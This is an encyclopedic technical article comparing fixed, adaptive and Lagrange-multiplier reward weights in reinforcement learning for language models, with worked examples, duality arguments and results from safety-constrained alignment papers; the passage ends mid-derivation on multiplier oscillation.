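# Adaptive and Lagrangian reward weighting versus tuned fixed weights in language model reinforcement learning

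## What are fixed and adaptive reward weights?

In reinforcement learning, reward weighting combines several scores for one piece of behaviour into the single number that the model is trained to increase. For a language model, the scores might cover whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and how long it is. Developers can use fixed weights, which they choose before training, or adaptive weights, which a rule changes while the model trains. Adaptive weights are meant to balance the scores well without a long search for the right values. Researchers disagree about whether they work better than well-chosen fixed weights, and much of the disagreement depends on what exactly is being compared.

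### From one reward to several

The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. Each training step samples responses, scores them and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) stated the goal as maximising the expected value of a reward $r(x, y)$, which came from a second model that they had fitted to human choices between texts. If answers can be checked, as in mathematics, a program can supply the reward instead, but the optimiser still receives one number per response.

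A reward of 0.6 means little by itself, since it may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. The training signal is therefore the advantage, which measures how much better a response scored than expected. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates the expected score with an extra network. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), now common for reasoning tasks, samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The formula, as *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) gives it, is

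$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

This is group normalisation. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response, and a negative one lowers it. The size of the advantage scales the gradient.

Most set-ups add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the reward:

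$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the learned reward is still valid. In their style tasks it also kept the text coherent, which the human raters had not been asked to judge. GRPO usually includes the penalty as a separate term in its objective, as in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026). Even a run with a single reward therefore balances two quantities, the reward and the penalty, and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty.

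Training can involve several rewards because people want more than one thing from a response. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, note that separate component rewards allow finer measurement, and that a developer can retrain or replace one without changing the others. Separate scores can also be easier to collect. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. But components can conflict. A refusal may score well on safety and badly on helpfulness, so someone has to decide how much weight each gets.

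The simplest way to combine rewards is a fixed weighted sum, $r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$, whose weights stay constant throughout training. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) describes constant, manually set weights as common practice in fine-tuning large models. Suppose a model gives four responses to one maths problem. Each response earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, minus a length penalty of $w$ per thousand tokens.

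| Response | Correct | Tokens | Reward, w = 0.5 | Advantage, w = 0.5 | Reward, w = 2 | Advantage, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 800 | 0.6 | 0.76 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| B | yes | 400 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| C | no | 200 | −0.1 | −0.76 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | no | 600 | −0.3 | −1.19 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

At $w = 0.5$, both correct answers gain probability, and the short one gains more. At $w = 2$, as at any weight above about 1.67, training favours C, which is short and wrong, over A, which is long and right. The table doesn't show which weight will produce the better model after thousands of steps. Finding out requires comparing several complete training runs. Tuned fixed weights are the weights chosen by such a comparison, with the number of runs and the selection rule stated.

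The effect of a weight also depends on whether it is applied before or after normalisation. In the table, the weighted rewards are summed and then normalised. The alternative is to standardise correctness and length separately, then apply the weights to these separately normalised advantages. With $w = 0.5$, response A then has an advantage of 0.33 instead of 0.76, because the lengths vary less than the correctness scores and standardising enlarges the differences between them. Group normalisation can therefore distort the balance that a developer meant to set.

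### Constraints and the Lagrange multiplier

To pick $w = 0.5$ is to declare how much correctness a thousand tokens are worth. Few people have a view on that. They are more likely to know that responses should average no more than 500 tokens, or that at most 1% should be harmful. The constrained form of the problem takes this kind of knowledge directly:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le d$$

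The cost $c$ is the score to be limited and $d$ is the threshold. The constraint applies to the average cost, so a model that meets it can still give some responses whose cost exceeds $d$. Dai and colleagues first required every response to be safe, but reinforcement learning cannot readily guarantee this, so they limited the expected cost instead.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

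$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \left( \mathbb{E}[c] - d \right)$$

When the average cost exceeds $d$, the bracket is positive and a larger $\lambda$ makes the expression smaller, so the minimisation raises $\lambda$. When the cost is below $d$, the minimisation lowers $\lambda$ towards zero. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier; *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) states this general case compactly.

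For any given value of $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant that does not depend on the policy. What remains for the policy to maximise is $\mathbb{E}[r - \lambda c]$, which is an ordinary weighted sum with weight $\lambda$ on the cost. At any single moment, then, a Lagrangian method and a fixed weighted sum are doing the same thing. They differ only in that $\lambda$ moves between model updates, and the step that moves it is the dual update:

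$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta \, (\hat{c} - d)\right)$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the average cost of recent responses and $\eta$ is the step size. In one example, the cost is response length in thousands of tokens, the threshold is 0.5, the step size is 1 and the multiplier starts at 0.2.

- The first batch averages 800 tokens. The multiplier becomes 0.2 + (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.5.
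- The model shortens its answers and the second batch averages 600 tokens. The multiplier becomes 0.5 + (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.6.
- The third batch averages 300 tokens, well inside the limit, and the multiplier drops to 0.6 + (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

Two more batches at 200 tokens would lower the multiplier to 0.1 and then to 0. The maximum in the formula stops it there because a negative multiplier would reward the model for length. In the second batch, the penalty rose even though the answers were already getting shorter, because the rule adds up past violations regardless of whether length is rising or falling. This can make multipliers overshoot and oscillate.

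Implementations differ in how they compute the multipliers. Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps it positive without clipping, and measure the cost with a moving average. Girgis and colleagues pass the multipliers through a softmax so that the weights on the reward and all the constraints add to one. Moskovitz and colleagues use a sigmoid to keep theirs between 0 and 1, but for equality constraints, where a score should hit a target exactly, they let the multiplier range from −1 to 1.

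All of these versions still have settings to choose. Over the three rounds of *Safe RLHF*, the threshold went from 0 to −3 and stayed there, the initial multiplier was 1, then 0.5, then 1 again, and the step size rose from 0.01 to 0.04. A threshold of −3 on the output of a learned cost model is hardly more intuitive than a weight. Girgis and colleagues avoid this problem by using costs that equal 1 when a response breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the rate of violations, and the threshold is a percentage that a person can give a reason for choosing.

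### Two families of adaptive rules

Adaptive weighting covers any rule that changes the reward weights during training in response to measurements of the run. In one family of these rules, mostly Lagrange multiplier methods, the weight changes in response to constraint violations and stops changing when the measured quantity equals its threshold.

A rule in the other family might give a component more weight the further it lies below a target score, regardless of earlier shortfalls. Another might use the variance of each component, or the covariance between components, to stop the noisiest one from dominating the sum. MO-GRPO, a method from Ichihara and colleagues, is in this family, and Girgis and colleagues describe it as equalising the influence of components whose variances differ. A rule can also act as a gate, as in GDPO, which can switch on certain rewards only after a prerequisite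 score has passed a minimum.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, proposed two further signals. One of their rules uses gradients: it estimates how much learning each component contributes to overall improvement and shifts weight accordingly, on the reasoning that a component which has stopped improving should not keep absorbing effort. The other follows progress of the trade-off frontier, also known as the Pareto front, which is the set of outcomes where no component can improve without another getting worse. They measure that progress by hypervolume. With two components this is the area between the frontier and a reference point that is worse on both counts, and a new checkpoint makes progress if it enlarges the area. The rule then multiplies the reward by

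$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta \text{HV})$$

where $\Delta \text{HV}$ is the enlargement. The factor is 0.5 for a checkpoint that adds nothing and approaches 2 for one that adds a lot.

This second rule fits the definition of adaptive weighting only loosely. The factor multiplies the entire weighted sum, so it doesn't change the ratio the developer set between accuracy, brevity and clarity. Ordinary group normalisation should cancel the factor when every response in a batch gets the same one, because doubling all the rewards in a group also doubles their standard deviation. In algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation, the factor acts more like a change in the learning rate.

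Rules in this second family, which are based on gradients or variances, generally don't guarantee where training will end up. A multiplier that works brings the model to a chosen average length, but these rules lead to whatever balance the signal produces, which may not be the one the developer wanted.

### The KL coefficient, an early adaptive weight

Language models had an adaptive weight well before the current interest in multipliers. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let $\beta$ vary:

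$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

With a target of 8 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of divergence) and a measured value of 10, the relative error is 0.25. The clip cuts it to 0.2, so $\beta$ grows by 2%, the most one update allows. At that rate, doubling $\beta$ takes about 35 updates. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that $\beta$ is in effect a Lagrange multiplier with the KL target as its threshold, since the excess over the target is exactly the gradient a multiplier would follow. Unlike a standard multiplier update, the rule changes $\beta$ by a percentage instead of a fixed amount and limits how fast it can move.

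Ziegler and colleagues introduced the controller to make runs comparable and did not present it as a way to get higher reward.

The adaptive KL controller has had mixed results in later work. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with the adaptive controller lost reward partway through a run, which the paper attributes to a KL term that grew until it dominated the reward. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still needed a search over initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, instead tuned a fixed coefficient. Human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

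OpenDILab's *lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* and PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* still implement the controller, but recent GRPO recipes tend to use a small constant coefficient or drop the KL penalty. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) sets the coefficient to zero. *AGPO* (2026) does the same after comparing zero with 0.0005 and 0.001. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark, at one attempt per problem, was 77.2% without the penalty and 76.3% with a coefficient of 0.001, though performance without the penalty declined when training ran for hundreds of steps. In the *Kevin* (2025) ablation, on writing GPU code, the reward leveled off with a coefficient of 0.001 but kept improving without the penalty. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty from plain GRPO barely changed average accuracy, from 53.37% to 53.97%.

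One exception is the GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which kept a penalty coefficient of 0.04 because training collapsed without it when reward was sparse. However, those were controlled experiments that trained models from scratch, and the penalty was for drifting from the policy that had generated the data. *GuirlVG* (2025), on locating elements in screenshots, also found results sensitive to the coefficient, and got its best results by scaling the penalty with each response's reward.

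These are individual recipes, not a survey. The comparisons in *AGPO*, *Kevin* and *Self-Aligned Reward* also set one constant against another, so they do not test the adaptive controller. The drift towards zero is probably partly due to the change of task. An exact check of a maths answer remains valid however far the model moves, unlike a learned reward model, so the penalty is less necessary.

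### What would count as a fair contest

Arguments for adaptive weights tend to conflate two claims. The first is that changing the weights during training reaches outcomes that no fixed weights reach. The second is that it reaches the same outcomes with less search for good weights. A fair comparison has to be designed to distinguish the two.

A comparison of fixed and adaptive weights needs to use the same component rewards for both, computed and normalised in the same way. Dai and colleagues compared their adaptive method with conventional training on a single overall preference, but this changed the annotations as well as the weighting, so either could explain any difference in results. They also compared it with fixed weighted sums of the same reward and cost models, which isolates the effect of the weighting much better.

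The fixed and adaptive methods also need the same tuning budget, counting any runs used to choose the adaptive method's thresholds, initial multipliers and step sizes. Moskovitz and colleagues, for example, set their baselines' fixed weights to the best found in 10 initial runs, the same number they had used to find thresholds for the constrained methods. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and Lu and colleagues tried three weightings of their components. The number of weights tried is not enough to show how strong a baseline is, because a grid that covers a wide range can still miss the good weights.

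Finally, the methods have to be compared at matched operating points, where an operating point is the balance between objectives that a trained model reaches. If an adaptive run reaches 80% accuracy at 500 tokens and a fixed-weight run reaches 82% at 700, neither method is shown to be better, because both results may lie on the same frontier. One solution is to adjust the fixed weight until that model also averages 500 tokens, then compare accuracy using enough random seeds to rule out luck. Another is to train each method at several settings and compare the whole frontiers. If the fixed weight matches the adaptive run at 500 tokens but took six runs to tune, the adaptive rule hasn't improved accuracy, but saving five runs could still be a good reason to use it.

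## Can changing weights reach a result that no fixed weights can?

For averages, the theoretical answer is mostly no. If a model can adopt any mixture of the behaviours available to it, the outcome a constrained method aims for is also optimal under some fixed weight. This argument, known in convex optimisation as duality, rests on assumptions that language model training only partly satisfies. Adaptive weighting can still remove the need to search for the right fixed weight, and it can change the path training takes.

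### Why a constant weight is enough

Every policy has an average cost $C$ and a net reward $R$, which is its average reward after the KL penalty. Suppose one policy has an average cost of 0.1 and another 0.5. A third policy could flip a coin for each prompt and answer as one or the other, which would give it an average cost of 0.3 and an average reward halfway between theirs. Its divergence from the reference model would be at most the average of their divergences, so its net reward would be at least halfway between theirs. By varying the coin's odds, we can do at least as well as any point on the straight line between two achievable outcomes, so we can treat the set of outcomes as convex here.

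Now let $V(d)$ be the highest net reward available to a policy whose average cost is at most $d$. Convexity means that each further loosening of the threshold buys no more reward than the one before, so the graph of $V$ bends downwards. Draw the tangent at the chosen threshold and call its slope $\lambda^*$. A curve of this shape never rises above its tangents, so every policy satisfies

$$R \le V(d) + \lambda^* (C - d), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad R - \lambda^* C \le V(d) - \lambda^* d.$$

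The right-hand side of the second inequality is a constant, and the best policy that meets the constraint attains it. That policy therefore maximises $R - \lambda^* C$, a fixed weighted sum. If the constraint doesn't bind, the slope is zero and the cost needs no weight. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, state the result for any number of constraints, provided some policy strictly satisfies all of them.

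Since $\lambda^*$ is unknown at the start, researchers can search for it with the dual update in one run or with a grid of fixed weights over several runs.

### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, there is a formula for where each weight leads. For a given $\lambda$, the best policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big((r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

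where $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add to one. The policy starts from the reference probabilities and shifts them towards responses with a high combined score, and a small $\beta$ makes the shift more extreme. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove this by rewriting the objective for one prompt and an arbitrary distribution $q$ over responses:

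$$\mathbb{E}_q[r - \lambda c] - \beta\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi_\lambda$, so each weight has exactly one best policy. The derivative of that policy's average cost with respect to $\lambda$ is minus the variance of the cost divided by $\beta$. Raising the weight therefore never raises the average cost, and a simple search can find the weight that gives an achievable target average cost.

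Take one prompt with two responses, each with reference probability 1/2, and set $\beta = 1$. Response A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Response B has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. The formula gives A a probability of

$$\frac{e^{2-\lambda}}{e^{2-\lambda} + e^{1}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1-\lambda)}}$$

which is the logistic function of $1 - \lambda$. Because only A has a cost, this probability is also the average cost. To bring it down to 0.2, the weight has to be $1 + \ln 4 = 2.386$.

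| Weight λ | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| 2.386 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

If a developer tries only fixed weights of 1, 2 and 5, the first two exceed the cost limit of 0.2, while 5 meets it but is higher than necessary and earns a reward of only 1.02. A multiplier that settles at 2.386 earns 1.20, but so would a fixed weight of 2.386. The developer could get close to that weight by halving the gap between 2 and 5 three times, with runs at 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375, the last of which has a cost of 0.202. So in this example the multiplier saves about three training runs.

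### Ties when there is no KL penalty

Without the KL penalty, the best policy in the same example always gives response A at any weight below 1, because A has the higher combined score, and the average cost is 1. At any weight above 1, the best policy always gives B and the average cost is 0. The constrained optimum, which gives A one time in five, maximises the weighted sum only at $\lambda = 1$. The duality argument therefore still holds, but A and B tie at that weight, so every other mixture is just as good and the weight no longer determines the mixture.

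Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, rejects the idea that the right multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one. In his example, an agent in a left-hand state can stay for no reward or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. Starting in the right-hand state earns +1 on both. If the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4, and the constrained reward must average at least zero, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3. But a problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, and here every such policy either breaks the constraint or gives up reward. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy wins equally often against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves that opponent nothing to exploit.

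Two papers on general reinforcement learning reach related conclusions. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a reward that stays the same over time cannot express a class of problems that includes constrained ones. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where no linear combination of the rewards produces the desired policy.

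Calvo-Fullana and colleagues find that changing the weights with ordinary multiplier methods also fails on such problems. In the two-response example, the multiplier would hover around 1 while the model switched between always giving A and always giving B. The average over time could come to 20% A, but no single checkpoint would have that mixture. They solve this by making the multiplier part of the policy's input and updating it while the policy is in use. For a deployed language model, someone would have to measure the cost of its live responses and feed the current multiplier back in, which is a much bigger change than using an adaptive rule during training.

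How much this matters for language models depends mainly on $\beta$. Any positive value breaks the tie, but a small one makes the right weight hard to find. In the example, a cost of 0.2 requires a weight of $1 + 1.386\beta$, which is 1.014 at $\beta = 0.01$. At the same $\beta$, a weight of 1 gives a cost of 0.5 and a weight of 1.05 gives 0.007. Recipes that set the KL coefficient to zero are the extreme case, $\beta = 0$.

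Real training sets, however, contain thousands of prompts, and the weight at which the preferred response changes differs from one to the next. Without a KL penalty, average cost falls in many small steps as the weight rises. If 1,000 equally common prompts each switch at a different weight, each switch moves the average by only a thousandth of the cost difference on that prompt, so some fixed weight comes very close to any target. A large jump requires many prompts to tie at the same weight because they share the same exchange rate between reward and cost, which could happen if both scores are simple pass/fail checks. Even then, an operator could still meet the target on average by randomly splitting requests, in the right proportion, between two fixed-weight models, one on each side of the target.

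### Limited networks and limited training

The coin-flipping policy is a mixture of output distributions, and a neural network cannot represent every distribution. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their output distributions. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the constrained problem is convex when the optimiser works directly on how often each action occurs, but not when it updates the policy itself. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, mention work by Zhang and colleagues on the resulting gap between the constrained problem and its dual.

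Suppose a network can reach only three outcomes, with costs of 0, 0.5 and 1 and rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1. If the cost is limited to 0.5, the middle outcome is the best one allowed. But no fixed weight on the cost gives it the highest combined score, because the third outcome scores higher at weights below 1.2 and the first scores higher at weights above 0.8. This happens because the middle outcome lies where the frontier dips below the straight line between the other two.

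A Lagrange multiplier doesn't solve this either. The model is still maximising a weighted sum at each moment, so if it optimises fully it jumps between the two ends. A penalty on the square of the violation could hold it in the middle, because that penalty is not a weighted sum of averages. A simpler alternative is to send half the requests to each of the two end models, which gives a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5, compared with a reward of 0.4 for the middle outcome. Some mix of two models beats any outcome in a dent, because a dent is by definition a region below the line joining two other outcomes. However, the operator then has to train and serve both models.

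It is unclear how large such dents are in big language models. Predictions in Huang and colleagues' experiments, described below, were accurate, which suggests that for moderate changes to a 7-billion-parameter model, training ends close to the result the unrestricted formula gives.

Early stopping is probably the more important exception, because the formula describes the end of optimisation and most runs stop well before that. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the best fixed weighting depends on how long training lasts, because a learned reward stops tracking quality if training optimises it for too long. When the number of steps is limited, the order in which a model learns things can also matter. For example, if a model is still learning to solve hard problems, a length penalty at full strength may shorten its answers before it has found reasoning that works, leaving few correct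 responses to reinforce. A weight that starts low and rises later could produce a better model than any constant weight in the same number of steps.

Duality neither supports nor rules out gains of this kind, so only experiments can show how large they are. The gains also don't require the weight to respond to measurements, since a developer could set the same low-then-high schedule in advance. This could be tested by recording the weights from an adaptive run and replaying them in a new run with a different seed. If the replay does equally well, the gains came from the schedule and didn't require feedback.

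### Rewards with a useful range and limits on single prompts

Some component rewards help only up to a certain level. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one reward for overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent. They measured quality with a separate set of text metrics. When they trained on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, quality rose and then fell, and they call the turning point a proxy point. They also used data from both sets of runs to fit a surface relating quality to the two rewards together. It peaked at different reward values from the two separate turning points, so the best level for one reward depends on the other.

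The duality argument also covers a ceiling on an average score, because a ceiling is another constraint. If the average must equal a target exactly, the tangent can slope either way, so the constant weight that holds the model there may be negative. Ordinary baselines that search a grid of positive weights would miss it. Moskovitz and colleagues also note that stopping early is difficult because different components pass their turning points at different times. With fixed weights, the developer must find a combination that brings every component to its own level by the end of the run, and the search gets harder with each component added.

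An inequality constraint only requires a score to reach a minimum, so its multiplier drops to zero once the score gets there, and the score may keep rising as the other components improve. An equality constraint pushes the score back down toward its target.

Limits on individual prompts are harder to handle. In the earlier two-response example, the costly response was worth 1 more than the safe one. If we add an equally common prompt on which it is worth 3 more, a shared weight of about 3.68 brings the average cost to 0.2, but the cost is 0.06 on the first prompt and 0.34 on the second. Holding each prompt at 0.2 takes two weights, 2.386 and 4.386. Both are constants, so the duality result still holds, but a single shared weight cannot hold both prompts at 0.2. Neither can a single adaptive multiplier, since it also applies one value to every prompt. A practical compromise might be to set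 a threshold and a weight for each category of prompt.

A limit on every response is stricter still, and Du and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, relax it to a limit on the average. The strict version is hard to meet because, under the formula for the optimal policy, no finite weight reduces a response's probability to zero. In the two-response example, the model still produces A about once in 8,000 responses at a weight of 10. Changing the weight during training doesn't help. Filtering the model's outputs would be a more direct way to enforce the limit.

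### Computing the multiplier before training

Because the formula predicts where each weight leads, a developer can use it in reverse to find the right weight without any trial runs. The right weight minimises the dual function

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right) \right] + \lambda d$$

whose slope is the threshold minus the average cost of $\pi_\lambda$. At a positive minimum the two are equal. Every term uses responses from the reference model, which already exists. The developer samples several responses per prompt, scores them once, and gives each one a weight of $\exp((r - \lambda c)/\beta)$ relative to the others for the same prompt. The weighted average of the costs then estimates the cost after training, for any $\lambda$ and without touching the model. The same scores can serve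 for other thresholds and other values of $\beta$.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with one safety constraint and $\beta = 0.1$. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and computed a multiplier for each of eight safety margins. A margin is the required improvement in average safety score over the reference model. They then trained one model per multiplier, holding the multiplier fixed, with a form of direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses with one marked as better. They chose which response to mark at random, with odds set by the combined score.

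| Fixed λ | Predicted safety improvement | Measured improvement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall inside the measured interval, counting the last one, which is at the upper end of its interval. In the other two cases, the trained model was slightly safer than predicted. At the three largest weights, the predictions are all in the upper part of the interval, so those models may have fallen a little short of their margins. This is a good match for a calculation made before training. However, the intervals come from resampling the evaluation data and don't include the variation between training runs. The safety scores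 also come from the same model that supplied the training signal, so the results show that the method hits a target on that score, but not that the responses are safe.

The calculation depends more on the number of responses per prompt than on the number of prompts. Huang and colleagues found that the multiplier settled with around 600 prompts for reasonably large margins, but came out too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially when the margin was strict. This is probably because the calculation weights responses exponentially by score. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores 1 point higher than another gets about 22,000 times its weight, so the estimate depends mostly on the few best responses to each prompt. A small sample may not contain any that are both safe and helpful.

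Huang and colleagues also claim to reduce computation by at least 25%. Each of their models took about 15 hours on one GPU, compared with the 20 hours on a faster GPU that Moskovitz and colleagues reported. Not all of this saving can be credited to the fixed multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a much smaller model with PPO, which has to generate new responses throughout training, whereas preference optimisation can reuse existing ones. Huang and colleagues estimated the running time for Safe RLHF because they had no published figure.

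Chittepu and colleagues apply the same calculation without training the model. Their method, LARA, finds $\lambda$ by binary search on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, then uses $r - \lambda c$ to choose among the model's outputs. In the simplest version, best-of-N sampling, the model writes 20 responses and LARA returns the one that scores highest. In the results below for Llama-3.2-3B, a lower cost means a safer response.

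| Threshold | Computed λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | infeasible | – |

The constraint held at every feasible threshold. At thresholds from −3.50 to −4.25, the cost was about 0.13 below the limit. Some of this margin is probably deliberate, since Chittepu and colleagues use the upper end of a confidence interval for $\lambda$ as a precaution. Tightening the threshold from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies the right weight by about ten, because the model has almost no safer responses left to choose from. Someone who picked weights from a small grid would have trouble finding the right ones.

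LARA's guarantee applies to methods that choose between whole responses. Best-of-N only approximates the formula, because it takes the top response instead of sampling among the responses. Chittepu and colleagues advise using at least as many responses for best-of-N as in the calibration. They describe the computed weight as a heuristic for methods that steer the model token by token.

When Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with trained models, Safe RLHF, which adjusts its multiplier during training, had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. That result doesn't favour adaptive weights over fixed ones, because Safe RLHF changed the model and LARA didn't. The measured effect of $\lambda$ also depended on the judge. It was clear in scores from separate reward and cost models, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely differed between a weight of zero, the computed weight and a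 larger one. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini not separating the two qualities, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the scoring models. It could also be that the weight shifts learned scores more than it changes the responses in ways another judge would detect.

Both methods work best when the final policy stays near the reference model, because samples from the reference then include the kind of response the trained model will give. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks can move a model much further from the reference. With a KL coefficient of zero, the calculation can't be done, because the formula divides by $\beta$. In those settings a developer has to find the weight by training, either over several runs or by adjusting it during one.

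## Why do multipliers lag, overshoot and oscillate?

The plain dual update adds up past violations, so a Lagrange multiplier keeps rising until the violation ends. By then it is too high, and the model over-corrects while the multiplier slowly falls. Whether these swings grow or die out depends on the shape of the objective, the step sizes, and how old and noisy the cost measurements are.

### A running total of violations

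If we ignore the floor at zero, $K$ dual updates in a row give

$$\lambda_K = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (\hat{c}_k - d)$$

The multiplier is therefore its starting value plus a scaled running total of every violation so far, minus any slack. Engineers call this integral control. A heater that worked this way would be at its hottest just as the room reached the right temperature. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses this description to explain oscillations in the training of simulated robots under safety limits.

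Suppose a developer limits average response length to 500 tokens, and the model starts well above that. The weight on the length penalty rises with every update, but at first it is too small to make much difference. Once it is large enough, the answers get shorter, but the weight keeps rising until the average reaches 500. By then it is far above the value that would hold the length steady, so the answers keep shrinking until the weight falls back to that value. They are now well under the limit, so the weight falls further and the answers grow again. The weight is at its lowest when the average passes 500, so the answers exceed the limit again and the cycle repeats.

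In this cycle, the cost peaks a quarter of a period before the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues show the same pattern in one simulated robot task, where the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training.

Computing the best multiplier at each step would not solve the problem, because the multiplier would switch between two extremes. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero whenever the cost is below the threshold and the largest allowed value whenever it is above. Taking small steps avoids this switching, but it also makes the multiplier depend on costs from many earlier steps.

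### The smallest example

Let $u$ be the excess cost and $v$ the multiplier's distance from its correct value. The cost falls when the multiplier is too high, and the multiplier rises when the cost is too high:

$$u \to u - 0.1v, \qquad v \to v + 0.1u$$

Both updates happen at once, using the old values. The table starts with the cost 1 above its threshold and the multiplier exactly right.

| Step | Excess cost u | Multiplier error v | Stage of the cycle |
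|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | violation, weight rising |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | cost at its threshold, weight near its peak |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | over-correction, weight falling |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | cost at its threshold, weight near its lowest |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | new violation, larger than the first |

The growth follows from a short calculation:

$$(u - 0.1v)^2 + (v + 0.1u)^2 = 1.01\,(u^2 + v^2)$$

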